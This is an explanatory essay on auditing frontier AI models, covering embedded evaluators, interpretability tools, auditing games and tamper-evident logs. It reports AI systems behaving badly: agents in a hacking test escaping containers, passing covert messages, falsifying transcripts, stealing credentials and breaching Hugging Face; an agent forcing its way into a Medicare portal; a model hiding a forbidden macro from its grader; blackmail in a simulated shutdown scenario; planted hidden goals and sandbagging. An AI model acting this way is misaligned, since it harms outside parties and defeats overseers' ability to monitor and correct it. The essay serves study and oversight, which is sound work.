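OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. CNBC reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and that OpenAI disputed this. Whoever is right, employees who fear for their jobs will tell an embedded evaluator less.

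On 22 October METR and Redwood published a broad summary of a trial of embedded evaluation, in which each sent one researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August to test its system for monitoring AI agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers saw internal code and documents, but were escorted and used OpenAI's devices. OpenAI received a 61-page report. It could redact sensitive information from the public summary, and the evaluators had agreed not to disclose on their own whether it had done so.

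OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying that the access would help outsiders "uncover failures we may not have anticipated". Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the terms:

- Apollo Research will place six people inside OpenAI for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. It will publish two reports.
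- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards good outputs. It will set its own priorities within that run, but the scope is narrower than METR had proposed.
- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests of its models' behaviour, with a longer follow-up planned for early 2027. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
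- Goodfire, an interpretability company, will study models during training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of them.

Apollo's terms are better for readers than those of the summer trial. OpenAI may redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not redact a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

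Critics say the agreements fall short of what Altman promised. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can often approve the members of the evaluators' teams and choose which staff they speak to. Balesni and the two other dismissed researchers argued that these conditions make it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants. Mowshowitz considers all four projects worthwhile but points out that none checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Apollo's project has roughly the length and access of an audit at assurance level 2, but it covers a few claims about models, not the company as a whole.

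### Protecting secrets during an audit

Developers have good reasons to be cautious about giving auditors access. Anyone who stole a model's weights could run it without the developer's filters, and thieves have already taken research secrets from at least two frontier developers, according to Brundage and colleagues. An auditor who works for several developers could also accidentally carry ideas between them. Auditors need to keep their tests secret too, because the tests lose much of their value once a developer has seen them.

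Supervised rooms are the simplest protection. Companies considering a merger already use "clean rooms", where a few people can study confidential records without taking them away. Those people stay out of any business decision that the information might influence. An auditor can learn a great deal this way, but using the room doesn't prove anything about the model, and she will still remember what she has read. She is also less independent if an employee watches her work, since the developer may learn what she is testing. Anthropic and OpenAI have discussed having staff observe embedded evaluators and barring those evaluators from working at a rival at the same time. The second rule would protect secrets but make auditors scarcer.

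**Redaction rules** apply when the auditor publishes her report. They cost little to operate, and a good rule lets the auditor mark each gap and explain how much it matters to her conclusion. Readers still have to trust her account of the missing evidence. Brundage and colleagues suggest arbitration when the auditor and the developer disagree about a redaction. The arbitrator would need access to the full report.

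**Secure hardware** can let an auditor test a model without seeing its weights or showing the developer her tests. Some chips can run software in a secure enclave, a sealed area that even the computer's owner cannot read. The developer puts in the encrypted weights, the auditor puts in her encrypted test cases, such as loan files, and only the agreed results come out. The chip also signs a record of the software it ran, so the auditor has evidence that nobody swapped the program. However, she must trust the chip's manufacturer, and the record does not show that the developer gives its customers the same model.

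The software group OpenMined has tried this method with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute on Nvidia's H100 chips. According to Brundage and colleagues, by January 2026 the group had used only small systems that were not in commercial service. A frontier model runs on many chips at once, and engineers would have to protect every chip and the connections between them.

Cryptographic proofs reduce the need to trust a chip. The developer first publishes a short digital fingerprint of the model's weights. This fingerprint would almost certainly change if anyone altered a single weight. When the auditor submits a loan file, the developer returns the model's summary of the file and a mathematical proof that the model with that fingerprint produced it from that file. A zero-knowledge proof can show this without revealing the weights.

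Such a proof would prevent the trick in Goyal and colleagues' second task, because a developer could not produce a valid proof for an answer to a different question. It would not establish that the summary was accurate or that the developer had no other models. Producing the proof also takes far more computation than writing the summary, and the amount grows with the size of the model. Brundage and colleagues reserve cryptographic records of training for levels 3 and 4, where they expect the whole audit to cost several million dollars a year.

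Secure enclaves and cryptographic proofs can show which computation took place, but not whether managers ignored a warning before a release. Auditors have to read internal messages and talk to staff to find that out, so a company-wide audit will still depend on supervised access and redaction even if the technology improves.

### The shortage of auditors

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop frontier models, acknowledges that few organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments. Apollo's project at OpenAI took six people four months, or 24 person-months. Similar projects at all nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index would take 216 person-months, or 18 people working for a year, to answer one set of questions once.

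Large consulting and accounting firms could supply staff quickly, but they are also the most likely to have other business with developers. Many independent experts own shares in AI companies. Brundage and colleagues would let some of these experts do limited technical work if they disclosed their holdings and worked under a lead auditor who owned no such shares. Brundage and colleagues also suggest training academics as auditors and creating an accreditation system so that buyers can identify competent auditors.

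The risk of being sued may keep some auditors away from the most dangerous models. A firm that earns $500,000 from an audit could face a claim for many times that amount if the developer's share price fell after a critical report. Brundage and colleagues favour limited legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow recognised practice. If the protection were too broad, however, people harmed by a fault that a careless auditor missed might have nobody to sue.

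## Looking inside the model for audit evidence

An auditor with white-box access can open the weights of the model that writes the loan summaries, but she will see only billions of numbers. Recording the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it reads one applicant's file, is more useful. Activations change with every word the model reads or writes, and several methods turn them into evidence about why a summary left out a missed payment.

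The model may have failed to retain the payment while processing the sixty pages. It may have given the payment little weight because the applicant paid a week later. Or training may have led it to leave out bad news because people preferred favourable summaries. The bank could address the first problem by submitting shorter files and the second by writing clearer instructions. The third would be a reason to stop using the model.

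### Probes

Probes, which Goyal and colleagues used to simulate auditors, can predict a single fact from a model's activations. To build one for missed payments, the auditor could run 1,000 loan files through the summarising model, half of them with a missed payment, and record the activations at the end of each file. The simplest kind of probe learns one weight for each activation, multiplies the two, and adds up the results with a constant. A real model has thousands of activations at each layer, but with three the sum might be

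score = (0.1 × 0.2) + (2.0 × 1.5) + (0.5 × −0.3) − 1 = 1.87,

where the first number in each bracket is the probe's weight. A score above zero is a prediction that the file contains a missed payment.

Suppose the probe correctly classifies nearly all of a new set of files and gives a high score to the file whose summary omitted the payment. Then the information had reached the model's activations, but the model may not have used it when writing the summary. A probe also detects only what its builder chose to look for, and it may do much worse on unfamiliar cases, as the lie detectors in that experiment did.

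### Features and circuits

An auditor who does not know what to ask could use a sparse autoencoder instead. Most individual nodes in a language model respond to a jumble of words and ideas, because the model represents more concepts than it has nodes. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild each set of activations from a few patterns in a large dictionary:

activations ≈ (2.1 × pattern A) + (0.7 × pattern B) + …

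Researchers call these patterns features. Features come without labels, so a person or another model reads the passages where a feature is strongest and describes what they have in common. If pattern A is strongest in sentences about overdue rent and unpaid bills, the auditor might label it "late payment". She can then check whether it is active when the model reads the applicant's March statement. To test whether the model uses the feature, she can strengthen it artificially and see whether the payment then appears in the summary. Anthropic once strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge until its model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

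The dictionary is far from complete. Amodei wrote in 2025 that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in one medium-sized model, but that even a small model might contain a billion concepts. On those figures, the company had found about 3% at most. The labels can also mislead. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes that a label may work well on one set of texts but fail on different data.

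Circuit tracing links features into a sequence of steps. Amodei gives the example of asking a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The "Dallas" feature activates "Texas", and "Texas" and "capital" together activate "Austin". In the loan file, a trace might show that "late payment" activated "repaid soon afterwards", which made the model less likely to mention the late payment.

Anthropic traced a real omission of this kind before it released Claude Opus 4.6. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491. Testers had rigged the model's calculation tool to return 492, but the model answered 491 without mentioning the conflict. The trace showed that the model had already computed an answer ending in 91 while reading the question, and that this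 earlier result outweighed the tool's. A trace can explain one output in fair detail, but it takes a lot of work. In 2025, Amodei wrote that researchers had found only a small number of circuits by hand, out of the millions he expected in a model.

### Turning activations into words

Two newer methods produce text that an auditor can read directly. Gurnee and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It lists the words that a model's activations, at a given point, make it more likely to produce then or later. The researchers measured how a small change in one layer's activations alters the network's final layer, and averaged the effect over 1,000 prompts to obtain a table of numbers, J. Apart from a rescaling step,

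word scores = W × J × activations,

where W is the table that the model itself uses to convert its final layer into a score for each word. The averaging removes effects that are peculiar to one text.

If the highest-scoring words for the loan file were "late", "arrears" and "minor", the auditor might infer that the model had registered the missed payment but treated it as unimportant. A word such as "hide" would be more worrying. But the lens shows only concepts that match a single word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary, and it misses much of the model's processing. Anthropic reports that a model can still write fluently and recall simple facts when researchers block the patterns that the lens detects, so a routine omission might leave no sign in the lens.

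A natural language autoencoder describes a model's activations in whole sentences. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train two copies of the model under study. The verbaliser turns a set of activations into an English description, and the reconstructor tries to recover the activations from that description alone. Training reduces the average squared difference between the original and recovered activations, and the finished systems accounted for 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals.

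This training rewards descriptions that help the reconstructor, whether or not they are true. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a particular chronicle that the passage never mentioned. A description of the loan file might refer to a missed payment in May when the real one was in March. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise readers to rely on themes that recur across neighbouring words, and to confirm them by other methods. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced the number of false claims by rewarding accurate ones, but the descriptions became vague when they did this throughout training.

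The method also requires a lot of computation. A sixty-page file might contain 40,000 tokens, the short units of text that models process. If each description takes 300 tokens, describing every position would take 12 million tokens. An auditor would have to sample positions and might miss the one that mattered.

### Auditing games

Researchers test these methods with auditing games, in which they deliberately put a flaw into a model and ask people who do not know what it is to find it. Marks and colleagues ran the best-known one in 2025. They first trained a model on invented documents about a fictitious Oxford study. The study listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, the systems that score a model's outputs during training. One was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of these biases in its answers and to conceal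 that it was doing so.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the hidden aim. Those three had the weights and the training data, while the fourth had only black-box access. Some of the successful teams used interpretability tools well, but the training data contained the invented documents, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that access to this data was crucial. The game supports giving auditors more access, but it does not show how much the interpretability tools contributed.

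Bricken and colleagues automated the game by replacing the human teams with an AI agent. The agent succeeded when its sparse autoencoder was trained on data that included the invented documents, and failed when those documents were missing. The autoencoder may have worked partly as a search engine for incriminating text.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then gave an agent a natural language autoencoder but no training data. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the agent found the hidden aim in only 12% to 15% of attempts, but agents with other tools found it in less than 3%. Agents that could search the collection containing the invented documents did well without the autoencoder, and adding it did not help.

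AuditBench covers far more cases. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

The agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts using ordinary conversation alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the model. It used another AI model to write many varied openings, which the audited model then continued as plain text, outside the usual chat format. Tools that used the model's internals raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but made the agent slightly worse on the hardest group, the models with the strongest training against confession. Average success on that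 group was 22.2% across all tools.

One reason is that the agents used the evidence badly. In models that cheated on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder picked out features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agents kept asking general questions about coding. A better investigator might have got more from the same tool. When the hidden behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation, the sparse autoencoder raised the number of successful attempts from one to eight out of 16, though two of the tools that did not use the model's internals reached 15.

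The UK AI Security Institute and its partners made the game harder by including models that were not sandbagging, which means performing below their real ability on tests. In Taylor, Black and colleagues' *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team prepared two models that sandbagged and three that did not but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team spent 160 person-hours trying to tell them apart. It classified one model correctly, missed a sandbagging model and wrongly labelled all three models that were not sandbagging.

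Probes gave the second team some of its best evidence on one sandbagging model, but the distracting habits also triggered them. The team then had another 80 hours in which it could train the models. Training on a single correct example of the task was enough to restore a sandbagging model's full performance, but it sometimes improved sound models too, and the team still classified only two of the five models correctly. A developer could use such training to remove sandbagging without knowing whether the model was sandbagging.

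Gurnee and colleagues also compared flawed models with clean ones. In the model from the Marks game, the Jacobian lens showed the words "reward" and "bias" even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared in a version without the hidden aim. But the researchers already knew the aim, so they knew which words to count. In another model, which had learned to cheat on programming tasks, words such as "fraud" and "secretly" appeared during ordinary coding requests but not during requests on other subjects, so an auditor who tested that model only on loan files would have missed them.

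### Use before release, and the 2027 goal

Anthropic has used these methods in its pre-release checks. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. Descriptions from a natural language autoencoder kept referring to the user as a Russian speaker, well before the model wrote any Russian. This led researchers to look for faulty training data, and they found examples with the questions translated into English but not the answers.

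In another case, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro, a type of programming shortcut, in a task that prohibited macros, and added a line to its code stating that it had used none. The descriptions characterised this line as a way to mislead the grader, though nothing in the model's written output did. Bazzani and Mossing report a similar case from the training of Claude Opus 4.8, in which researchers found signs of reasoning about a grader that neither the prompt nor the answer mentioned.

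These methods may be especially useful for judging other tests. One safety test checked whether Opus 4.6 would take destructive actions while writing code. In 16% of cases, there were internal signs that the model was treating the situation as a test, although it never said so. The same signs appeared in less than 1% of real conversations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues caution that such percentages are useful for comparing tests but do not measure how strongly a model "believes" it is being tested.

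Gurnee and colleagues put Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a simulated office where it could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down, and it never did so in 180 runs. When they suppressed the model's internal patterns for words such as "fake" and "fictional", it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. An auditor who relied only on the original test would have found no blackmail attempts.

Anthropic ran these investigations on its own models and chose which cases to publish. To repeat them, an outsider would need the model's weights and, for a natural language autoencoder, enough computing power to train two more copies of the model. Some outsiders now have such access, including Goodfire at OpenAI.

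In his April 2025 essay, Amodei said Anthropic aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. The results it had published by late 2026 fell well short. Its automated auditor missed a single planted aim in at least 85% of attempts when it had no training data, and Anthropic calls this test a toy model of the real problem. The pre-release cases are more encouraging, but several began with strange behaviour that testers had noticed, so they do not show what share of problems the methods would catch. Amodei also did not define "reliably" or "most model problems", so Anthropic has considerable freedom to decide whether it has met the goal.

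### Doubts about the evidence

A readable description can be wrong about the detail an auditor needs. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, points out that training never requires a description to rule out a false alternative. He tested one publicly available autoencoder, using its own reconstructor to judge between descriptions. The reconstructor picked the true description over one from a different conversation in all 320 comparisons. When the false description differed from the true one in a single claim, it picked correctly only 60.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. That result comes from just 35 comparisons and is about one and a half standard errors above chance. If the loan summariser's autoencoder were similar, its descriptions would show which applicant's file the model had read but might not settle whether that applicant had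 missed a payment.

Defenders can reply that the descriptions capture something the model uses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took a description of Opus 4.6 planning to end a line of verse with "rabbit" and changed the rabbit to a mouse. They then converted the edited text back into activations and fed the difference into the model. In about half the attempts, the line ended in a rhyme that fitted the edit.

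These methods can reveal information that is missing from the text in front of the model, which counters the further objection that they may only rewrite that text. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (a 2026 paper) tested this on models that researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The word appeared in the descriptions at 14% to 27% of positions, although it was not in the prompts. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) recovered the secret word for most of their models by describing how each model's activations differed from the original model's.

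Methods of reading a model's activations may be less useful for working out what would have changed its answer. Bazzani and Mossing cite a study in which several such methods predicted the effect of changing a prompt no better than reading the transcript did. An auditor who wants to know whether clearer instructions would have kept the missed payment in the summary should probably just change the instructions and run the file again.

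Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, argued in 2025 that the field was unlikely to produce a reliable detector of deception in advanced models. Researchers who find no sign of deception may have missed it. Gurnee and colleagues similarly acknowledge that well-practised misbehaviour might bypass the patterns their lens can read. Nanda still thinks interpretability is worth pursuing as one safeguard among several. Tests of a model's outputs cannot prove the absence of a flaw either, but an auditor can use them alongside interpretability.

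Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued the same year that trying to explain models through their small internal mechanisms is misguided, because the behaviour of complex systems often cannot be reduced to a few simple parts. They preferred to study patterns across a whole network. The AuditBench results partly support this view, since sparse autoencoders added little there. The case of the Russian replies is evidence against it, at least for newer methods, which do not try to list every part of a model.

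Cynthia Rudin raised a more basic objection in 2019, arguing that people making high-stakes decisions should stop trying to explain opaque models and use models simple enough to read. She reasoned that any explanation simpler than the model must sometimes be wrong, because one that always agreed with the model would amount to the model itself. She also disputed the assumption that readable models are less accurate. On well-organised data, such as tables of incomes and debts, they are often as accurate as opaque ones. For example, a few rules based mainly on age and past offences predicted rearrest about as accurately as the secret software that some American courts use.

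This is a strong argument against letting a language model decide who gets a loan, because a readable scorecard may work just as well. It is a weaker argument against using a language model to write the summaries. No short list of rules can summarise sixty pages of letters and bank statements, and Suzuki and Wang's proof suggests that no model of ordinary language can be both accurate and short enough to read. A bank could follow Rudin's advice and use a scorecard for the decision, but still give it a summary that left out a missed payment.

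### Why a law needs error rates

If legislators required inspection of a model's internals, which Amodei considered premature in 2025, they would have to decide what should happen when a model failed, and that depends on how often the inspection is wrong. Suppose that 2% of models have a serious flaw, and that a test catches 80% of the flawed models but also flags 5% of the sound ones. For 1,000 models, the results would be:

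| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Sound | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

Only 16 of the 65 flagged models, or about 25%, are flawed. Of the 935 that pass, 4 are flawed, or about 0.4%. If the law blocked every flagged model, it would stop about three sound models for each flawed one. But if a flag only led to a closer investigation, the same test would be valuable, because investigators would find a flaw in about one in four models instead of one in 50.

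Small changes in the error rates greatly affect how much a test result reveals about a model. If the test flagged 1% of sound models instead of 5%, about 62% of the flagged models would be flawed. If it caught only 35% of flawed models, about 1.4% of the models that passed would still be flawed, so a pass would offer little reassurance.

Nobody has established these rates for any interpretability method on frontier models with flaws that arose by themselves. The published tests give only fragments:

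| Test | Success on flawed models | False alarms on sound models |
|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | 3 of 4 teams found the one flaw | No sound models |
| Taylor and colleagues, first stage | 1 of 2 models | 3 of 3 models |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | 35.5% of attempts with conversation alone, 58.0% with the best tool | No sound models |
| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, no training data | 12% to 15% of attempts | No sound models |
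| Gurnee and colleagues | Warning words in both models | Almost no warning words in the clean versions |

In AuditBench, the agent must always offer ten guesses, so it would wrongly flag every sound model. Its success rate therefore does not measure how accurate a pass-or-fail test would be. Taylor and colleagues state that they had too few models to estimate detection rates. To be 95% confident that a test flags fewer than 5% of sound models, researchers would have to run it on 59 sound models with no false alarms, because 0.95^59 is just under 0.05.

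Even a large test with planted flaws might give the wrong rates. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that a behaviour planted by narrow training may be easier to find than a flaw that developed gradually, because the training may leave traces. Taylor and colleagues suspect that the planted behaviour in their own models was harder to find, because one team had designed the models to fool the other. Even if a regulator knew exactly how accurate the test was, it could not work out how many flagged models were really flawed, because the share of frontier models with serious flaws is unknown.

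## Records of what deployed systems did

Inspecting a model's internals may show how it tends to behave, but when something goes wrong, people first need to know what it did. Suppose the bank goes from using AI for summaries to using an AI agent for small loans. The agent reads the file, looks up the applicant's credit history, drafts an offer, and releases the money once a loan officer approves. It then lends $20,000 to someone with three missed payments. An investigator with only the offer letter could not tell whether the agent, the officer or the bank's instructions were at fault.

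### What to record

| Record | What an investigator could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Model version and settings | Whether the supplier had updated the model since the bank tested it |
| Instructions, and every document the agent read | Whether the bank's instructions were faulty, or the applicant had hidden a command in a letter |
| Outputs | What the officer and the applicant received |
| Tool calls and their results | Whether the agent looked up the credit history, and what came back |
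| Permissions | Whether anyone had authorised the agent to release $20,000 |
| Human approvals | Who approved the loan, when, and what was on her screen |
| Chain of thought | What the model wrote about the missed payments before it drafted the offer |

A tool call is a request from the model to another program, such as the credit agency's database. Each entry also needs an exact time so that the investigator can put the events in order. Approvals are easy to record badly. If the bank stores only the officer's name and a tick, the record shows that she agreed to the loan, but nobody can tell whether she ignored the missed payments or never learned of them.

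### Detecting changes to the log

A bank that expects a lawsuit has a motive to alter its log, and so does an intruder. A common protection is to link each entry to the one before it through a digest, a numerical fingerprint like the one a developer can publish for a model's weights. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, but a toy version is enough to show the method. Give each entry a code number, start from a digest of 0, and let

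new digest = last two digits of (7 × previous digest + code of the new entry).

| Entry | Code | Digest | Code after tampering | Digest after tampering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent reads the file | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Credit check finds three missed payments | 45 | 29 | 46 | 30 |
| Officer approves the loan | 30 | 33 | 30 | 40 |

Here somebody has changed the second entry to "no missed payments", which has the code 46. That changes its digest and every digest after it. An auditor who noted the final digest, 33, before the change will get 40 when she repeats the calculation, so she knows the log has changed.

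An auditor needs a separate record of a log's digests to detect tampering, even when each digest is calculated partly from the one before it. Whoever controls the log can change an entry and recalculate all the later digests, and the new chain will look consistent. If a bank sends its latest digest to a regulator every evening, it can rewrite no more than a day's entries without risking discovery. The regulator does not need to hold any loan files.

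A chain of digests cannot prove that an entry was true when the computer wrote it, or that the log records everything the agent did.

### Storage, privacy and access

Storing the text costs little. A sixty-page file of 40,000 tokens takes up about 160 kilobytes, so a bank that logged 1,000 of them a day would add about 58 gigabytes a year, which fits on a memory stick. Searching a developer's records can cost far more. In October 2026 OpenAI was using about 7,000 specialised chips to review some 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) for misbehaviour by its agents, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

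The loan agent's log contains payslips and bank statements, so it is worth stealing for as long as the bank keeps it. The bank may also have to delete an applicant's data after some years. If it stores the documents elsewhere and puts only a digest of each one in the log, it can delete them without breaking the chain, and an auditor can still check the remaining entries.

A loan applicant might reasonably see the entries about her own loan, and an examiner might see a sample from all loans. An investigator needs every record connected with one incident, but the bank may not have them all. AI developers often give customers such as the bank only a summary of the model's chain of thought, partly because competitors could train their own models on the full text.

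### The Hugging Face breach

The fullest public account of such records concerns agents that OpenAI was testing rather than a product in use. In July 2026 the company ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a program through a particular flaw and retrieve a secret string. Some of the 898 tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI states in its technical report on the incident that no model had ever solved 198 of them.

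OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they all fetched software packages from the same server. One agent left messages there as folder names, and others read them and replied in the same way. Agents also found a route through the server to the internet, where they collected login credentials left exposed by users of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran commands on 41 of the production workers that process the company's datasets, and copied four private collections of code.

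Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July. OpenAI linked the break-in to its own agents only on 20 July, when its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its investigators had found the same account and the name of OpenAI's package server. The match between the two companies' records was convincing because they had kept them separately.

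OpenAI then asked METR and Redwood to examine how the agents had behaved. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimated that roughly 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files through the improvised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

The investigators had a copy of 1.2 million entries from the board, most of them fragments of files, and about 1,300 transcripts. Each transcript recorded one agent's actions and chain of thought, and was often millions of tokens long. OpenAI had found most of the transcripts by searching for the board's address. The investigators got the figure of 700 by using AI agents to search all the transcripts for participation in the attack.

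To find out how much was missing from the transcripts, they drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the action that had written each one. They found it for 93 messages and identified the probable author of six more. They concluded that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the activity on the board, though with a sample of 100 the true share could plausibly be between 86% and 97%.

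An earlier set of about 285 transcripts, selected by OpenAI, was much less complete. The investigators could trace only three of 15 messages about the attack to it, and OpenAI, in a larger check of its own, estimated its coverage at roughly 30%. The investigators received the fuller set on their third visit and only then discovered that some entries were false.

Agents had broken out of their sealed containers and interfered with the program that carried out their commands. The transcript could then show one command while the computer ran another. In one trial, a command that should have printed "REAL" printed "SPOOFTEST". At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained such mismatches. The investigators found only small, obvious experiments but could not rule out subtler ones.

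A chain of digests would have preserved these false entries. A better check is to compare the log with a second record kept at the other end of the tool call. If the loan agent's log shows a credit check that the credit agency's log does not, one of the two logs is wrong.

OpenAI states that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors read. This is consistent with the investigators' finding only if those logs are different from the one OpenAI handed over.

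OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator's rights over the system that held it. Wijk and colleagues thought it unlikely that agents had deleted or altered messages but could not rule it out. If OpenAI had sent digests of the board to a separate machine every hour, investigators could have checked all the earlier entries against them. The agents began signing messages after one accidentally posted under another's name. By the end of 13 July, at least 19 of them had published cryptographic keys, and they had sent 429 signed messages.

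The transcripts also changed the explanation of the attack. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents had been looking for test answers in Hugging Face's datasets, and OpenAI's report describes their aim similarly. Wijk and colleagues looked at 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. About 60 seemed mainly to want information about how the test was scored, and about 30 wanted solutions or other agents' logs. The agents had already worked out how to generate the secret strings, but in their chains of thought they assumed that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject any string they had not obtained through the intended flaw. OpenAI had not set up such a check. The proportions are rough because an AI model sorted the motives and the investigators did not have time to inspect its work in detail.

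Records are of little use if nobody acts on them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several signals. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged unusual traffic, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the package server as a message board. The staff on call advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. OpenAI rebuilt the server after a second alert on 5 July and resumed the tests on 7 July.

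OpenAI has since extended its use of AI monitors that read chains of thought. It says the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, though OpenAI had already studied that case when it made this assessment. Monitors also raise false alarms. A monitor that raised one in every million runs would raise 1,000 in a billion runs. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity whenever they cannot dismiss a severe alert within 30 minutes.

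### Limits of the outside investigation

Goyal and colleagues point out that the only external investigation was restricted. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and could address only seven questions, agreed in advance with the company. The researchers could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

OpenAI was more cooperative than this list suggests. The researchers were originally meant to have two days, but the company invited them back twice when they pointed out gaps in the data. OpenAI said its own staff could not use the main model either, because the company had deactivated and encrypted it. METR took no payment, though the researchers used about $400,000 worth of free computing from OpenAI. They said OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where their report noted it. But OpenAI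 let them publish only 30 verbatim extracts from the chains of thought, while their private report had more than 100.

The agreed questions did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards had been adequate, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether it belonged to a wider pattern. OpenAI itself addressed the training, and found that cheating had increased over the runs that contributed to the main model. The Decoder reports that METR has called for independent researchers to investigate such causes, and that METR acknowledges this could take weeks or months.

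According to Goyal and colleagues, no law required OpenAI to report the breach to California. SB 53, the state's law on frontier models, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", which it defines narrowly in terms of death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody and began in an evaluation.

### The Medicare portal and the cost of delay

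OpenAI soon found other cases when it searched its older records. On 18 June 2026, three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, an agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, after the portal denied it access to some of the data. The agent obtained aggregate health statistics and the names of internal files, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

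The Australian government released nearly 100 pages of emails and messages about the case on 23 November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses them to date each step. The agent got in on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, 54 days later, and the company took another 29 days to notify the government. Its email of 10 September went to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff noticed it a day and a half later. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

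Most of this delay would have happened even with better logs. OpenAI already had the record in June, but nobody had searched it. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that OpenAI had then waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts. He said it had learned to notify people even with partial information. The government was responsible for the last nine days of the delay.

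According to Information Age, Kwon also agreed at the hearing that the breach might never have been discovered without OpenAI's email. The portal's operator had not detected it, so only OpenAI, the company responsible, had a useful record of it. By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that the company was reviewing tests as far back as November 2025.

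OpenAI has since shown that it can give notice faster. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, it now monitors models in real time during training, and it told the government of New South Wales about a later incident within 48 hours. Anthropic told the inquiry that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breach of an Australian government site, but outsiders cannot check this without access to the transcripts. Australia is considering making it mandatory to report such incidents, which OpenAI supports.

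### The chain of thought as evidence

Without the chains of thought, investigators of the Hugging Face attack would have known which commands the agents ran but little about why. One agent wrote that attacking outside systems was beyond the intended scope, but continued because its task was impossible and other agents were doing the same. In all the transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that raised the possibility of alerting a human in their reasoning, and none of them alerted anyone.

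The chain of thought is an imperfect record of how a model reached its answer. A model can leave out something that affected its behaviour, as Claude Mythos Preview did when it used a forbidden macro and wrote nothing about misleading the grader. The text can also be too compressed to interpret. In several extracts, Wijk and colleagues marked passages whose meaning they could not establish.

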